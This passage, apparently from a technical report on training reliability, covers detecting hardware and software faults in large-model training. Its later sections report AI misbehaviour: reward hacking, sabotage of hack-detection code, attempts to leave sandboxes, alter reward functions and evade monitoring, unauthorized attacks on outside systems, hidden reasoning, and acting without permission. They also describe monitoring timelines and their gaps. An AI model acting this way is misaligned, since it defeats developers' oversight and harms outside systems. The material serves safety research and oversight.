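Sampling is enough to find a recurring defect. If a unit gets one operation in a billion wrong and the replay checks one in a thousand, the replay will catch an error after about a trillion operations on average, which takes an accelerator only seconds. Google reports no loss of speed and says the replay has found defective chips that every other test missed. It doesn't say how many, or what share of faults the replay catches.

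### Alarms and recomputation

Software can also watch for suspicious updates. Altenbernd and colleagues measure the typical update size in each group of weights and call the largest one R. Their alarm goes off at step t if

|R_t − R_(t−1)| > μ/(α × √ΔG)

Here μ is the average change in R during warm-up, ΔG is the rise in the gradient norm since the previous step, and α sets the sensitivity. With α = 0.05, a change in R triggers the alarm if it exceeds 20μ when the norm rises by 1, or 10μ when the norm rises by 4. An infinite or not-a-number norm also triggers the alarm.

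After an alarm, the system recomputes the step. This brought the loss back to its fault-free value at all three model sizes and slowed training by about 1%. However, the team switched the fault off during recomputation. A permanent defect could produce the same wrong answer twice, especially with deterministic kernels, so it would be safer to repeat the step on a different chip. The formula also can't raise an alarm when the gradient norm stays level or falls.

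TrainSDC combines several defences. It computes queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. It checks whether the size of a layer's output on one rank is out of line with the other ranks, and it scales the gradients as described above. Xia and colleagues compared it with other methods on models with about 1 billion weights (Llama) and 0.6 billion (Qwen), injecting 813 faults over about 800 steps:

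| Method | Slowdown, Llama / Qwen | Excess loss on Llama, 10 wrong values per fault | Excess loss on Llama, 100,000 wrong values per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | none | 0.017 | diverged |
| Checksums on attention | 7.7% / 36.7% | 0.018 | 0.107 |
| TU Berlin alarm | 12.1% / 11.2% | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| TrainSDC | 1.7% / 6.8% | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

The TU Berlin alarm slowed training by about 1% in its inventors' tests and by more than 11% here, so the slowdown depends heavily on the implementation. The comparison also favours TrainSDC, because its developers designed it around this kind of fault. All the faults were temporary. If a permanent defect corrupted both computations of the queries in the same way, their fingerprints would match.

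Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, conclude from work at ByteDance that existing methods for detecting silent data corruption (SDC) either add too much overhead or are too inaccurate. Their system, AEGIS, splits detection into two stages, a sensor and a verifier.

### Doing the work twice

Running every computation on two chips and comparing the results would catch almost any error confined to one of them, but it needs twice as many chips. SpareTrain (Xia et al., 2026) reduces this overhead by using work that training already repeats. To save memory, many systems discard intermediate results in the forward pass and recompute them in the backward pass, so a second result is already available for comparison.

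Ma and colleagues suggest a form of duplication that needs less hardware. One spare group of chips would repeat the work of a different data-parallel rank at each step and compare the gradients. With 1,000 ranks, this adds 0.1% to the hardware. If a step takes 20 seconds, the spare group would check every rank in about five and a half hours. It would miss brief faults, but would probably find a chip that makes errors at most steps the first time it checks that chip's rank. Google has used spare machines and step replay for a similar purpose in training Gemini.

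### Checksums for matrix multiplication

A checksum can test a matrix multiplication without repeating it. Take these two matrices:

A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8]

Their product is AB = [19 22; 43 50], whose columns add up to 62 and 72. The same totals come from adding up the columns of A, which gives 4 and 6, and multiplying this row by B:

4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72

If a chip returns 51 instead of 50, the second column adds up to 73 and the check fails. A similar check on the rows shows that the error is in the second row, so the software can locate and correct it. For large matrices, the check adds little arithmetic. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and columns takes about 2n³ operations, while the column check takes about 4n², or 0.05% as many when n is 4,096. But the chip also has to read the data again, which takes time.

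Rounding weakens the check. Suppose the chip returns 50.25 instead of 50 and adds up the column in bf16. The exact total is 72.25, which is halfway between the nearest bf16 values, 72 and 72.5. The rule for ties rounds it to 72, which is the correct total, so the check misses the error.

In larger matrices, the two ways of computing a total round differently even on a healthy chip, so the check has to allow some difference. Ma and colleagues used this tolerance:

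tolerance = k × u × ‖A‖ × ‖B‖

Here k is the number of products in each sum, u is the relative spacing of the number format, and ‖A‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A. Suppose k is 4,096, every entry of A is 1 or −1, and every entry of B is 0.02 or −0.02, with random signs. In fp32, u is about 0.00000012, so the tolerance is 164, while a typical entry of the product is about 1.3 in size. An entry could therefore be wrong by more than 100 times its typical size and still pass.

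This tolerance covers the worst possible rounding, so one based on measured differences could be much tighter. The formula doesn't work for bf16, because it requires k × u to be at most 0.01 and in bf16 this product is 32. When Ma and colleagues tried the check in bf16, it raised false alarms on healthy machines.

In fp32, the check regularly flagged errors on only one of the faulty machines and found few or none on the others. Apart from the loose tolerance, one possible reason is that the check's extra work made the faults rarer. Another is that some faults occur outside matrix multiplication, in which case the TU Berlin experiments, which injected faults only into matrix multiplication, would miss an important kind.

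### What protection is worth

Llama 3's figures give a rough idea of how much slowdown is worth accepting for protection. Slowing a 54-day run by 1% adds 13 hours. With six incidents, protection has to save more than about two hours per incident to make up for that, which is plausible when engineers have to find the faulty chip and rewind the run. At a slowdown of 6.8%, TrainSDC's higher figure, it would have to save nearly 15 hours per incident. Full duplication on the same chips would double the length of the run, so it would have to save nine days per incident.

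Screening between jobs and sampled replay are therefore the easiest defences to justify, followed by a spare group that checks each rank in turn. Ordinary checksums add more overhead than these and performed poorly on real faults. Stronger protection could still be worth the overhead in a short, final stage of training, where one late spike can ruin the model and leave no time for recovery.

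## Telling a fault in the recipe from a fault in the system

Suppose the loss of a large run jumps from 2.0 to 3.5 at step 50,000. The recipe may have become unstable, the batch may contain bad text, the code may have a bug, or a chip may have returned wrong numbers. The loss curve can look the same in all four cases. When Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into the forward pass, they saw small loss spikes that they could not distinguish from normal training behaviour.

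The largest attention score is more informative. It normally changes smoothly from step to step, but some of the injected faults suddenly raised it to between 3,000 and 3 × 10²⁰. An unstable recipe can also produce large scores, so a sudden jump is a better sign of corruption than a high score. But only faults in one kernel had this effect, so normal scores don't rule out a hardware fault.

In most cases, engineers have to experiment to find out whether the recipe or the system is at fault. This can be slow, so they should run the quickest experiments first. Wen and colleagues cite a production platform where diagnosing an escalated training failure took 34.7 hours on average.

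### Five tests for one spike

The basic tool is deterministic replay, which means rerunning a step with the same inputs in a system built to give bit-for-bit identical results. The system has to restore the weights, optimizer state and progress counters, then use the same batch, the same random numbers and kernels that add in a fixed order.

The replay should start a few steps before the spike. The system computes each step's loss before making that step's update, so a bad update at step 49,999 can't affect the loss until step 50,000. In the TU Berlin experiments, a fault made the update size jump immediately, while the loss rose gradually over the following steps.

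| Test from the saved state | If the result changes | If the result stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Same batch, same chips | A passing chip error or a timing-dependent software fault affected one of the runs | Rules out a passing error |
| Same batch, other chips of the same type | At least one chip in the two groups is faulty | Rules out a defect in an individual chip |
| Different batch, same chips | The original batch helped to cause the spike | Rules out that batch as a necessary cause |
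| Same batch, one system setting changed | The fault is in code or arithmetic that the setting affects | Rules out code that only one of the settings uses |
| Same batch, small independent reference | The system departs from the recipe | Rules out a fault in the parts and steps compared |

In the two replays, a change means any difference in the bits. In the batch test, it means the spike disappears. In the last two tests, it means a difference above the noise floor.

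If a deterministic system gives two different results for the same computation on the same chips, one of them must be wrong, and neither the recipe nor the data can explain the difference. Without determinism, a retry is much weaker evidence. The K2 team's largest run got past one spike after a longer rewind, but small rounding differences may have been enough to avoid it.

A permanent defect can pass this test. If a damaged circuit returns 7 for 2 × 3 every time, the replay also returns 7 and the two runs match. Altenbernd and colleagues expect a repeated step to give a different result because a GPU doesn't always assign the same work to the same circuits. But the assignment might not change, or the defect might affect a part that all the circuits share.

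Repeating a step with the work moved to different chips exposes a permanent defect, and it doesn't always require spare machines. Suppose chips 1 to 4 process shares A to D of a batch. Before the chips exchange gradients, the software records a checksum for each share, a short number computed from all the bits of the result. It then repeats the step with each share moved to the next chip, and share D moved to chip 1. If chip 2 is faulty, it gets B wrong the first time and A wrong the second time. Only the checksums of A and B change, which identifies chip 2 because no other chip processed both.

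Meta compares whole servers in a similar way. In its job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues attributed 37 unexpected interruptions, or 5.5%, to a single category covering numerical problems and silent data corruption. Many needed manual investigation, so the team built a tool that runs the same deterministic training job on individual servers and compares the results. To make the job repeatable, the tool turns off flash attention's optimizations and automatic selection of the fastest kernel. These changes alter the load on the chip, so the tool could miss a defect that appears only under the normal load.

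If a spike disappears when engineers switch to a different batch, the original data may still be harmless. Google's PaLM experiment showed that the same batches can cause a spike from one checkpoint and none from another, so engineers also need to try the original batch with different weights. A spike caused by a software fault that only certain data trigger would also disappear with a new batch.

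Changing how the chips divide the work, or which attention kernel they use, should change the result only by rounding error. If the difference is larger, engineers know which code to inspect. They have to change one setting at a time, because when a run recovers after six changes, as Trinity Large did, they can't tell which one helped.

A small, independent reference program can check the loss and gradients of a few layers using the real weights and the real batch. Without one, a smaller job can still isolate a fault. Wen and colleagues describe an eight-machine run of DeepSeek-V4-Flash that ran out of memory because every chip in the last pipeline stage requested hundreds of gigabytes at once. They reproduced the error on one machine in about three minutes, and it also occurred when they divided the work in other ways, which ruled out pipeline parallelism and communication between machines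 as causes. They then found an attention operation whose memory use grew faster than the length of the text, and their formula for that memory use exactly matched all 16 requests in the logs.

All five tests rely on the saved state being correct. If a fault damaged the weights 10,000 steps earlier, a correct system will reproduce the spike, and the recipe will appear to be at fault. Engineers can rule this out only by going back to an older checkpoint or by comparing the run with one that never had the fault.

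### What Gemini 2.5's replays found

Google used deterministic replay throughout the training run behind *Gemini 2.5*. In its earlier large runs, finding a machine that silently corrupted data could take many hours. Training stopped during the search, and the team then had to repeat many steps that might have been corrupted.

In the newer system, one program controls all the chips and monitors the training metrics. When a step looks suspicious, the system repeats it immediately and compares checksums of intermediate results from each device to locate the error. Chips that begin to make intermittent errors are typically removed from the job within minutes.

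The system replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays revealed real hardware corruption. The share of all steps with confirmed corruption was therefore

0.0025 × 0.06 = 0.00015,

or about one step in 6,700. In a million steps, there would be 2,500 replays, of which 150 would reveal corruption and 2,350 would not.

Most alarms therefore had another cause. Google doesn't break them down by cause, but difficult batches and ordinary instability are likely explanations. A suspicious metric is weak evidence of a bad chip until a replay produces a different result.

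Checking still takes little time. At the same rate, a run as long as Trinity Large's would need about 350 replays. At 20 seconds each, these would take about two hours out of 33 days and find about 21 corrupted steps. The real rate depends on which chips are used and how many, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Google's figure also excludes corruption that never made a metric look suspicious and defects that gave the same wrong answer twice.

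### SmolLM3 and the repeated seeds

Hugging Face planned to train SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, on 11 trillion tokens, using 384 GPUs for nearly a month. Tests on 100 billion tokens looked good, but the full run had four problems in a row, and the most serious was the hardest to see.

Within hours of the launch, training speed dropped sharply. Hugging Face suspected the hardware and found that the shared storage was overloaded. The team moved the data to each machine's own disks, but shorter drops continued. They could reproduce these drops on any single machine they chose, which ruled out a few bad machines as the cause. The main remaining difference from the earlier tests was the planned number of training steps. Cutting it from 3.2 million to 32,000 made the drops smaller. The cause was the data loader, the software that feeds text to the model, which built an index that grew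 with the number of steps.

After the team replaced the data loader, the loss became noisier. The new loader read sequences from each document in order, so one long, low-quality code file could fill an entire batch. Anyone looking only at the loss might have blamed the data or the learning rate. Shuffling the sequences beforehand solved the problem.

Training then ran smoothly for two days, with the loss falling and benchmark scores rising. But at about one trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was doing worse than the older, 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 had done at the same point. SmolLM3 was larger and had better data, so it should have been ahead.

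Hugging Face had already tested the changes to the architecture and the data, so the team turned to the training software. SmolLM2 had fitted on one GPU, while SmolLM3 used tensor parallelism to split each layer between two. The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with SmolLM3's recipe twice, once with tensor parallelism and once without. The run with tensor parallelism consistently had a higher loss and lower scores.

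The cause was the random starting weights. A program generates them from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Both ranks used the same seed, so their parts of a layer started with related values instead of independent ones.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that two units in a layer, one on each rank, start with identical incoming and outgoing weights. They compute the same value, receive the same gradient and remain identical after every update. If every unit were duplicated this way, a layer with 8,000 units would have only 4,000 different ones. SmolLM3 may not have come close to this extreme. Hugging Face reports only that the starting weights were correlated, and that the model kept improving but learned less efficiently.

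The team fixed this by adding each rank's number to the seed. Runs with and without tensor parallelism then matched in both loss and benchmark scores. As a further check, the team trained a 3-billion-weight model with SmolLM2's recipe and one with SmolLM3's. As expected, the larger SmolLM2-style model beat the original 1.7-billion-weight one, and SmolLM3 beat both. The team restarted the run, which lost one trillion tokens of training, about 9% of the planned total.

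Replaying a step on other chips would not have found this fault, because the chips worked correctly. A one-step comparison with and without tensor parallelism would probably have missed it too if both programs had loaded the same weights, since the code computed correctly from bad starting weights. The test found the fault because each run generated its own starting weights.

### GPT-4.5 and the fault nobody suspected

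OpenAI's engineers described a different kind of fault in a 2025 talk about training GPT-4.5. According to *GPT-4.5*, a set of notes that quotes the talk at length, the run crashed between once every hundred and once every thousand steps. The engineers said crashes this rare were easy to dismiss, but they kept looking for the cause.

Other symptoms seemed to have separate causes. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, an automatic summary of the talk, the team voted on the most likely explanation, and the correct one got the fewest votes. The cause was a fault in a simple summation function in PyTorch, the public library that OpenAI's code was built on. An engineer found it by reading through code paths that most users never reach, and fixing it removed all the symptoms.

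timewell.jp names the function as torch.sum and adds that only certain data and code paths triggered the fault, which made the program access the wrong part of memory. The team had first suspected its own, more complicated kernels. OpenAI mostly used those kernels and called PyTorch's functions only in corner cases where speed mattered little.

Accessing the wrong part of memory could explain the variety of symptoms. It can crash the program or return whatever number is stored there, and the outcome can change from one step to the next. A replay on other chips would have reproduced the failure and pointed to the software if the data alone had determined the outcome. But if the contents of memory also mattered, some replays would have passed, and the fault could have looked like a bad chip. This is an inference, since the talk's summaries don't describe such a replay.

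The evidence for this case is weaker than for SmolLM3, where Hugging Face published the changed code and described the runs that tested it. The three accounts of this case agree on the main points, but they all rely on the same talk, so their agreement confirms what OpenAI's engineers reported, not whether the diagnosis was right.

Still, a fault in a shared library is plausible. Wen and colleagues cite a study of deep-learning software in which half of dependency bugs showed up in a different component from the one that introduced them. OpenAI had also built tools to distinguish hardware faults, data corruption, machine learning mistakes and timing faults in the code, but about half of the signs that looked very bad to the team were harmless.

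### A good forecast exposes system faults

The more precisely developers can predict a run, the smaller the system faults they can notice. Suppose they forecast a final loss of 2.00 and have good reason to think a correct run would land within 0.01 of it. If the observed loss is 2.05, the system must account for at least 0.04 of the gap. If the forecast could be off by 0.06, the same loss could come from a system with no faults. Scaling-law fits are often too uncertain to justify a margin of 0.01 for a much larger run.

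SmolLM3 shows that a rough forecast can be enough. The team only needed to know that a larger model with better data should beat its predecessor, and they could do this without knowing the exact loss.

A forecast based on small runs can also miss a fault that those runs share. If an error in the code raises the loss by 2% at every model size, the curve fitted to the small runs is 2% too high, and the large run matches it. Hugging Face's earlier tests of the 3-billion-weight model had used the same faulty tensor parallelism, and their results had made sense. Comparison with SmolLM2 exposed the fault because SmolLM2 had been trained without that code. At least some of the runs behind a forecast should therefore use different software or a different way of dividing the work.

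### A tolerant model hides them

Features that make a recipe stable can make system faults harder to see. In one test, Altenbernd and colleagues injected the same kind of fault with and without gradient clipping. Without clipping, one corrupted gradient made AdamW's average of squared gradients infinite, so updates fell to zero and training stalled. With clipping, training continued and produced a better model, but the faults were less obvious because the loss rose only briefly after each one.

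Developers can keep the protection of gradient clipping and still detect the fault by recording the gradient norm before clipping. In these experiments the norm was usually about 2, while harmful faults in the backward pass raised it to between 100 and 10¹⁹.

A stable recipe can also make the remaining alarms more informative. At Gemini 2.5's rates, a million steps would produce 2,500 alarms, 150 of them from corrupted hardware. If a more stable recipe halved the other 2,350, the share of real corruption would rise from 6% to 11%. This assumes that the recipe causes those other alarms and that the same 150 faults still trigger alarms, though some of the milder ones might go unnoticed.

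### Recipes tuned on faulty software

Developers tune a recipe by running it, so they may unknowingly tune it to compensate for a fault in the system. Suppose an error halves every gradient. In the one-weight example of instability, each correct update multiplies the weight by 1 − ηc, where η is the learning rate and c the curvature. If a developer chooses a learning rate that makes ηc equal 2.4, the error reduces its effective value to 1.2, so each step multiplies the weight by −0.2 and the weight shrinks toward zero. After someone fixes the code, the factor becomes −1.4 and training diverges.

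AdamW would largely cancel a constant factor of two in the gradients, but it can't compensate for updates that are lost to rounding. A developer might raise the learning rate until enough updates are large enough to change the bf16 weights. If an fp32 master copy were added later, all the updates would take effect, and that learning rate could be too high.

These examples are inferences, but Trinity Large's z-loss bug had a similar effect. Once the run had stabilized without the z-loss penalty, the network could tolerate only a hundredth of the penalty's planned weight. The full weight might have worked if applied from the start.

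Fixing a software fault doesn't always invalidate the recipe. SmolLM3's developers had made their choices partly using faulty software. After correcting the seeds, they repeated the important comparisons, and the recipe still beat its predecessor.

### What lower precision uses up

A stable recipe can tolerate some error in its gradients, and developers can use part of that tolerance to train faster by using fewer bits per number. This is an interpretation of the evidence, since nobody has measured the tolerance as a single number. But some recipes are stable in one format and fail in another. The GPT-2 models exploded in bf16, and the 8-billion-weight model diverged when every layer used a 4-bit format.

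It is less clear whether lower precision also makes training less tolerant of hardware faults. When Tyagi and colleagues simulated chip defects, fp8 runs crashed more often than fp16 runs, but the fp8 runs that finished stayed closer to normal.

Lower precision also makes software faults harder to detect, because it raises the noise floor. Wen and colleagues' gradient check allows an error of four times that floor. If the floor is 1%, the limit is 4%, and the check detects a fault that changes a component's gradient by 10%. If a format with fewer bits raised the floor to 5%, the limit would be 20% and the check would miss the same fault. Engineers can test the program's logic in higher precision first, but they still have to check the low-precision kernels separately.

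## When the model acts on the training system or writes its code

In reinforcement learning, the model can run programs, edit files and call tools as well as write answers, for example to fix a bug. It does this inside an environment, a sealed-off workspace with a task and a grader. The environment is part of the training system, and the grader's scores are used to update the model's weights, so a fault in the system can have a lasting effect on how the model behaves. Finished models also affect later training, because developers use them to write and check training software.

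### How a grader's mistake becomes a habit

Suppose a coding task counts as solved when its tests pass, but a flaw in the grader gives full marks to a shortcut that leaves the bug in place. Researchers call the use of such shortcuts reward hacking. A model can learn to do this without intending to cheat, because if it happens to try the shortcut once, the high score makes the shortcut more likely next time.

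In a simplified version of this process, an honest attempt succeeds 20% of the time, the shortcut always earns the full reward of 1, and the model starts by using the shortcut in 1% of attempts. Each round of training multiplies the odds of the shortcut by e^(0.1 × d), where d is its advantage in average reward, here 0.8. After n rounds, the odds are

(1/99) × e^(0.08n)

After about 57 rounds, the model uses the shortcut half the time. The average reward has risen from 0.21 to 0.60, but the share of tasks the model really solves has fallen from 20% to 10%. If honest attempts succeeded 80% of the time, the model would take about 230 rounds to use the shortcut that often, so the risk is greatest on hard tasks.

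Replaying a step on other chips would not reveal this fault, because the system correctly computes an update from a wrong score. Unlike a chip error, the fault has a larger effect as training continues, because the model learns to do whatever the grader wrongly rewards. To find it, engineers have to read the model's attempts or score a sample of them with an independent grader.

Anthropic found such a problem in February 2026 while training Claude Mythos Preview. According to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026), the model addressed comments to a "reviewer" in tasks that had none. It also added many warnings and caveats, because a reward meant to encourage honesty raised its score for doing so. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from three days earlier and changed the environment before resuming training.

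By spring, the company was creating environments faster than it could review them. In April, it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and checked them all. More than 10% had problems, including reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings, as ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) reports. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

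### Whether the habit spreads

A model that cheats on coding tests is a bigger problem if the habit changes what it does elsewhere. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it does in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about possible hacks, then trained it in real coding environments that Anthropic knew to be vulnerable.

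The model learned to reward hack, and its behaviour got worse in tests unrelated to the training tasks. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made it behave well in conversation, but it still behaved badly when it worked with tools.

The misbehaviour fell when the researchers prevented the hacking, used more varied safety training, or told the model during training that hacking was acceptable in this setting. The last method, called inoculation prompting, cut the misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still hacked in more than 99% of cases. This suggests that hacking leads to other misbehaviour partly because the model associates hacking with wrongdoing. The percentages don't describe a normal training run, since the team supplied the hacks and chose the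 vulnerable environments.

In 2026, Anthropic trained another model on 80 production environments in which reward hacking had occurred or seemed possible. In later simulations, the model tried to leave its sandbox, attack other systems, change its own reward function and evade monitoring. ITmedia reports that neither the model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved similarly.

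The comparison with the earlier version of the model is good evidence that the training caused the change. But training only on faulty environments exposes a model to far more faults than training on a mix in which roughly a tenth have problems, so the experiment doesn't show how much exposure is dangerous. Anthropic concludes only that a substantial amount of reward hacking may have this effect, and considers it one of several possible causes of misbehaviour.

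### When the grader sees the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor this text because a model that writes down a plan to use a shortcut is easy to catch. If the grader also sees the text, training rewards reasoning that the grader scores highly. The model may then keep using the shortcut and stop mentioning it.

OpenAI made this mistake in some of its reinforcement-learning runs. According to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training* (2026), a short news summary, the company disclosed in May that the reward mechanism had accidentally included chains of thought. The fault affected GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear sign that the affected models' reasoning had become harder to monitor. It fixed the reward code, extended its automatic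 detection of such faults and asked three outside groups to review its analysis.

That finding is reassuring but limited, because a test for hidden reasoning may miss reasoning that is well hidden. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that OpenAI's later Astra models became harder to monitor. Korbak had worked on finding the cause while at OpenAI. The added difficulty may be unrelated to the earlier fault.

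### Agents outside their environments

An environment should also limit what the model can reach. On 20 September 2026, an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) used a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot during training. If the grader had rewarded an answer obtained this way, training would have strengthened both the model's reliance on outside help and its tendency to leave the environment.

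More serious cases occurred in tests of finished or nearly finished models. In July, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. The same month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to both poor operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

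Anthropic's test environments had misleading faults. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but they did, and in one case a fictional target had the same name as a real website. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* contrasts an Anthropic model that wrongly treated its situation as a simulation with OpenAI's model, which it says attacked knowing full well what it was doing. Accurate instructions might have prevented some of Anthropic's incidents but would not have solved OpenAI's problem.

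### Pauses in training

Both companies stopped work because of problems like these. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods, then restored limited access after adding tests and a monitor that follows the whole sequence of the model's actions. When the company replayed some earlier cases with the monitor running, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. These replays could take a different course each time, unlike a deterministic replay of a training step.

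OpenAI put a major frontier training run on hold after the Hugging Face attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also had early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework.

| Announced or begun in 2026 | Developer | What stopped | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
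| February | Anthropic | Training went back three days | The model exploited rewards |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to production environments, for about a month | Reviews could not keep up |
| July | OpenAI | Internal use of a long-running model | The model acted outside its limits |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber abilities |
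| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | An agent reached a public chatbot |

OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer than the two weeks. Its August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, explains that the company first wanted to test its safeguards and gather more evidence of good behaviour on smaller runs. The smaller runs serve the same purpose as small tests of a learning rate and have a similar weakness, because a larger run may produce behaviour that they did not.

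OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert is about a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour even if OpenAI met both targets.

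The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation used for the text generation it covers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstates this as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. An extra 20% is one sixth of the combined total, and training also includes computation that isn't monitored.

In a separate decision in September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had already trained, because the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and pushed ahead with tasks without permission. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which quotes the Wall Street Journal's report, OpenAI hoped to run new reinforcement learning on the same base model, so it still trusted the pretrained weights enough to reuse them.

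### What a safety case for training would have to show

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to document why a frontier reinforcement-learning run is safe before they continue it. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls the safety case the ideal form of this documentation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The UK nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and other industries followed.

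A safety case, unlike a checklist, has to connect evidence to a conclusion. Suppose the claim is that agents in a run can't harm outside computers. The evidence might be that test teams failed to break out of the sandbox. Whoever writes the safety case must then explain why those teams were at least as capable as the model will be at the end of training, and what would limit the damage if they missed something.

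Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four kinds of argument a developer can make: that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. The first argument becomes harder to make as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the method to development as well as deployment, so a developer would have to justify training a system before releasing it.

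OpenAI's guidelines rely mainly on control and trustworthiness. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, summarizes the technical requirements:

- Developers review the data and graders, and use agents to find and repair environments that reward hacking. They also track whether the model recognizes tests and changes its behaviour.
- Several layers of security contain the model, and test teams keep looking for weaknesses. The system keeps tamper-proof records of what agents do.
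- A monitor looks for known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

Someone outside the team that wrote the case must then look for flaws in it and write a dissent, and the training team must reply. The chief scientist and senior leaders from research and safety review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If new evidence, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on it. After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause by removing parts of the training or sampling it again, and the company publishes the findings.

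### Objections to the method

OpenAI calls the full safety case a goal it has not yet reached, because new abilities make AI models less predictable than aircraft or nuclear plants. Specialists in safety engineering argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term without adopting enough of the method.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that most safety cases for AI focus on deployment. Those cases base their claim that a model is safe on tests that found nothing wrong, whereas engineers call an aircraft engine safe largely because of decisions made throughout its design. OpenAI's proposal partly answers this criticism by requiring a safety case before training continues. But it covers only reinforcement learning, and the paper warns against dividing a model's development into separately justified pieces.

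They also warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose criticism they discuss, argues that the method is bad for clear thinking and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case exists to gather evidence about risks from the start of development. Which of them is right depends largely on whether a bad finding can still stop the run. OpenAI intends its vetoes and required dissent to ensure that it can, but everyone who holds a veto works for the company.

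Mowshowitz says the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI carries them out in full, but he doubts that a list of known dangers can establish that a sufficiently advanced model is safe. If agents attempt 10,000 known violations, a monitor that catches 99% of them still misses about 100, and its catch rate for kinds of violation that nobody has thought to test is unknown. Mowshowitz would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if the safeguards stop it. Otherwise, good containment could hide the fact that a model is getting worse, just as gradient clipping can hide a faulty chip.

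In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety-case programme. The dismissals raised the question of whether employees could safely dissent. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports OpenAI's reply that the three had violated its rules on sensitive information and that their safety concerns played no part. The public statements are not enough to settle the dispute.

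### Outside checks and later proposals

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, has placed six people in the company for four months. It will test four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
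4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The first claim concerns the training system. Apollo can examine training data, checkpoints and records of training changes. Another assessor, Goodfire, will use the model's internal activity to monitor and debug training runs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but says their access is less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

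Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among its new processes and stated that frontier training should have no live internet access. Cutting off access prevents some accidents but also makes training less like the work the finished model will do, so good behaviour in training is weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

By 1 December, OpenAI had also proposed that developers adopt shared thresholds beyond which each must prove that its safeguards work before continuing. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that the thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to compare over time if the test text stays the same, but it doesn't show whether a model respects limits. OpenAI suggested that the first safety check cover how well people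 can monitor a model, but didn't specify the threshold or what would count as passing.

### Code written by an earlier model

A model that is not being trained can also affect training. Anthropic says that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports that Anthropic's engineers produced about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The 80% figure covers the whole codebase, so the share in training software could be higher or lower.

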